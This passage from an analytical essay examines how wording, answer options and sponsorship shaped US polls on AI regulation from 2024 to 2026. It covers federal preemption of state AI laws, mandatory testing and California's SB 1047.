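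The gap matters for the May poll because ARI had a detailed plan. That week it wrote to the White House to recommend mandatory testing, federal contracts only for companies that pass security reviews, and a permanent enforcement body in the Commerce Department. The poll shows general support for mandatory testing but has no questions on the other two proposals. The 71% who chose mandatory testing also did not have to say whether a federal testing law should override state AI laws or leave them alone.

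## How wording and sponsorship change the answer on state AI laws

Two polls from June 2025 asked voters about state AI laws, and their results seem to contradict each other. On 18 June, the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life, and the polling firm YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 about legislation to "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". The legislation was opposed by 55% and supported by 18%, while 27% were not sure. Two weeks earlier, Morning Consult had interviewed 2,065 registered voters for TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025). After reading some information, 76% preferred one national AI policy to separate policies in the 50 states.

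Each result supported its sponsor's position. The institute's scholars had criticised the moratorium for failing to protect children and families. TechNet (2025) presented its survey as showing that voters did not want AI policy left to state and local governments.

TechNet's question had no "not sure" option, so a fairer comparison leaves unsure voters out of the institute's poll. In that poll, 73% of voters gave an opinion and 55% opposed blocking the states, so 75% of those with an opinion were opposed. About the same share in TechNet's poll wanted a single national policy.

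Both results can be true, because a voter can want a national AI law and still oppose a ban on state laws before one exists. If the two polls describe the same electorate, at least 31% of voters opposed blocking the states and preferred a national policy, since 55% and 76% add up to 131%.

The institute's question gives no reason for the legislation and doesn't mention a national law that might replace the state ones. TechNet's question doesn't mention a ban on state laws or offer the option of having both the state and federal governments regulate AI, which 73% of Echelon's respondents wanted.

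### Choosing between one policy and fifty

Morning Consult asked TechNet's question twice. The first time, 71% chose the national policy. Respondents then read that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and gave their views on statements such as the claim that 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. One question did include the argument that "federal regulation is too slow", but asked only how worried respondents were about startups. When Morning Consult repeated the original question, 76% chose the national policy.

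TechNet's press release gives the 76% and leaves out the 71%. Still, the mostly one-sided material added only about four points, using the unrounded counts, so it doesn't explain the national policy's large lead. Just before giving the answers behind the 71%, though, respondents had already considered a statement in the policy's favor, that a single national standard would help America set standards for the rest of the world.

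The forced choice probably mattered more. When TechNet offered "don't know" as a response to its statements about national and state rules, around a fifth of voters chose it. The main question made those voters pick a side, "even if neither is exactly right". 70% also agreed that national standards would be crucial for compliance and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents", so many of the voters who chose a national policy may have expected states to keep some of their powers.

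Both sponsors asked again in November 2025, when Republicans were trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Family Studies asked about a provision in "a military spending bill" and dropped the ten-year limit. It found 57% opposed, 19% in support and 24% unsure, so 75% of those with an opinion were again opposed. TechNet found 71% support for a national policy before presenting its arguments and 75% afterwards. Opinion had hardly moved on either question, despite the Senate's 99–1 vote in between.

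The institute slightly overstated its November result when it wrote in its summary that majorities "across parties" rejected the proposal. Only 43% of Trump voters opposed it, while 25% supported it and 32% were unsure.

TechNet's November survey also tested two wordings of one statement. About half the respondents saw a statement that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and the rest saw the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". The first version won 64% agreement and the second 60%, a difference that chance could explain. Disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, which is more than chance would usually produce if Morning Consult divided the sample at random. Naming two powerful states, one Democratic and one Republican, made the argument for national control slightly less persuasive.

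### Polls by sponsors with less at stake

Fox News offered voters five answers when it asked who should regulate AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Among voters who picked some part of government, 57% chose Congress or the president over the states. TechNet found a much larger federal lead in a poll taken three weeks later.

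In its May 2026 poll, Fox no longer made voters choose just one body. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments. These shares add up to 144%, so many voters gave responsibility to more than one body.

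The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university survey, is the best independent check on TechNet's results. It surveyed 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel in February and March 2026. When asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure, the federal share is 78%, close to TechNet's 75% and 76%.

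TechNet's basic finding therefore doesn't depend on an industry sponsor or on the arguments its poll gave respondents. But the poll's format hid how many people had no view. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 42% were unsure which level of government should lead, according to a later release of the data by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. "Take the lead" is a weaker phrase than "a single national policy", because one government can lead while others also regulate.

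Echelon's poll for Common Sense Media had found almost the reverse of Annenberg's result, with voters trusting state and local leaders over lawmakers in Washington by 53% to 15%. The polls differ in sample and date, but the bigger difference is that Echelon asked which politicians voters trust, while Annenberg asked which level of government should regulate AI. A voter who distrusts Congress can still believe that a technology sold nationwide needs national rules.

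For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments that experts on each side had reviewed. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before use. Between 59% and 69% found each of the five arguments against testing convincing. The most persuasive was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power over AI programs. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, and in the end 79% supported the proposal.

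Some of that support was lukewarm. Only 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured a policy that they found tolerable at best. The survey is also weak evidence about state laws, because its questions covered only federal and international proposals. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) has the same limit. It found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, but such an agency could replace state regulators or work alongside them.

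### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter AI rules, has worded questions about them in more ways than any of the other sponsors. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* (2024), it says it was founded to advocate oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It also says that the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it will fill that role.

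The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The questions described different policies, so the range doesn't reflect wording alone. Support was 59% for government testing of AI models for national security risks and 78% for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation.

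A cleaner comparison comes from questions about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's. The ban was described in almost the same way each time, but 63% chose it over no regulation and only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. An option can win a forced choice easily because the alternative is unpopular. Similarly, 76% of voters in TechNet's poll preferred one national policy to 50 state ones, but that result doesn't show how they would choose between a national law that replaces state laws and one that sets a minimum and lets states go further.

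The question behind the 78% result didn't include a counterargument, although the report claims that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". In the full wording, given in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the option of mandatory standards mentions preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, but neither option mentions slower innovation or any other drawback of regulation. Three other questions did include critics' objections, and support for oversight on those was lower but still a majority, at 59%, 65% and 71%.

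The report also says the institute used split-sample experiments. The toplines give no group sizes for these, although they give respondent counts for questions that only some people answered. The same people may therefore have seen several versions.

The institute's question on state laws let voters say that states should be able to regulate AI "until Congress passes federal legislation", an option missing from both June 2025 polls. Half of voters chose it. They could have opposed the moratorium in the Institute for Family Studies poll and chosen a national policy in TechNet's without contradicting themselves. Another 20% of voters said states should set their own rules, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% were unsure.

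The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% to report that 70% want states to keep some authority, and calls preemption the weakest proposal it tested. A group that favored preemption could add the same 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would end state regulation either now or once Congress acts. The institute's statement that only 16% would preempt state laws is true only of preemption without a federal law to replace them. The middle option, which 50% chose, also leaves unclear whether a weak federal law would be enough to displace stronger state ones.

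### The case against sponsored polls, and the reply

The main objection to sponsored polls is that the sponsor can decide the outcome without falsifying anything. It chooses what to ask, which alternatives to offer, when to interview people and which numbers to put in the press release. Demand Progress, which opposes preemption, asked whether Democratic leaders should "work hard to block Republicans' policy" on state AI laws or work with the Trump administration on a compromise. A Democrat could easily answer that question out of party loyalty.

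The Institute for Family Studies asked a fairly plain question about the moratorium, but it has also asked a lopsided one. In September 2025 it asked voters whether Congress should prioritise making chatbots safer for children or passing legislation that would advance and subsidise the AI industry, such as preemption. By the institute's account, voters chose child safety by nine to one. Because the question tied preemption to subsidies and set it against child safety, we can learn very little from the margin about voters' views on preemption.

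Defenders of sponsored polls can reply that if a sponsor publishes the full wording and results, readers can check its claims instead of trusting them. TechNet's published topline includes the 71% that its press release left out. The AI Policy Institute's heading on one chart says every oversight measure it tested had more than 65% support among Republicans, but its published toplines show 61% of Republicans supporting government-led safety standards and 62% supporting required safety reviews.

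Groups campaigning on the issue also pay for questions that nobody else is asking, and without their polls there would be much less evidence of what voters thought while Congress was deciding on the moratorium. The Annenberg survey came more than half a year after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and the Maryland survey had no question about preemption.

Disclosure only partly solves the problem, because readers can't check a poll that a sponsor never published, and most people see the headline rather than the full questions and results. Using a reputable polling firm doesn't rule out biased wording either. The AI Policy Institute says it once paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results, but YouGov used identical wording, so the repeat tested the institute's sample and not its questions.

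TechNet, an industry group, and Annenberg, at a university, asked similar questions and got similar results, excluding unsure respondents. Sponsors seem to have influenced the results of these surveys mostly through which questions they chose to ask.

### The dispute over California's SB 1047

The argument about slanted AI polls had already come to a head in California in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Four polls that year produced very different levels of support:

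| Interviews | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Safety tests to prevent catastrophes, with no opposing argument | 77% | Not reported |
| July | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August | Fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs, with no supporting argument | 28% | 46% |
| September | Arguments from both sides, agreed with a sceptic of AI regulation | 62% | 25% |

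The May figure comes from David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). The firm didn't name a client in its memo, but Garrison Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the survey. The question described possible disasters, such as a shutdown of the power grid, and the "reasonable safeguards" that companies would have to add.

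The California Chamber of Commerce promoted the August poll. Respondents read that the bill could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they didn't implement "orders from state bureaucrats" (Rosenblatt, 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The question didn't mention safety. According to The American Prospect, the bill covered only developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which few small startups could afford.

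Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "push poll" question, a term for campaigning disguised as a survey. The chamber replied that the question drew on the bill's language about penalties. The chamber had given the poll to a Politico newsletter before publishing the full results later the same day.

Critics had also questioned the AI Policy Institute's polls, which found 59% support in July, then 65% and 70% in August. In September the institute wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of AI regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by the bill's supporters, calls this an "adversarial collaboration", a study that opponents design together so that neither can dismiss the result.

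The joint poll of 1,018 likely voters found 62% in support of the bill and 25% opposed, a lead of 37 points. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the July poll that the institute wrote alone, had found a lead of 39 points, so the earlier result was not simply a product of the institute's wording. But even in July, the answer depended on the question, with 59% supporting the legislation and only 47% saying that their representatives should vote for it.

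Ball's involvement did change another result. In July, the institute summarised the opponents' case as a complaint about fear-mongering and red tape that would drive companies out of California, and 16% of voters agreed most with the opponents. In September, the opponents' arguments included the danger of concentrating power in a few AI companies and the case for handling long-term risks nationally, and 28% sided with them. Two months of public debate may account for some of the increase, but the rest suggests that the institute had not given its opponents their best arguments when it wrote the summary alone.

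Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill about two weeks after the joint poll. Californians had also given the two polls opposite answers on which level of government should regulate AI. In August, Rosenblatt found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25% preferred the state. In the joint poll in September, the AI Policy Institute reports, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. Rosenblatt's respondents had just read about state bureaucrats and lost jobs, which may have pushed some towards federal regulation. Rosenblatt also didn't ask them what California should do if Congress did nothing.
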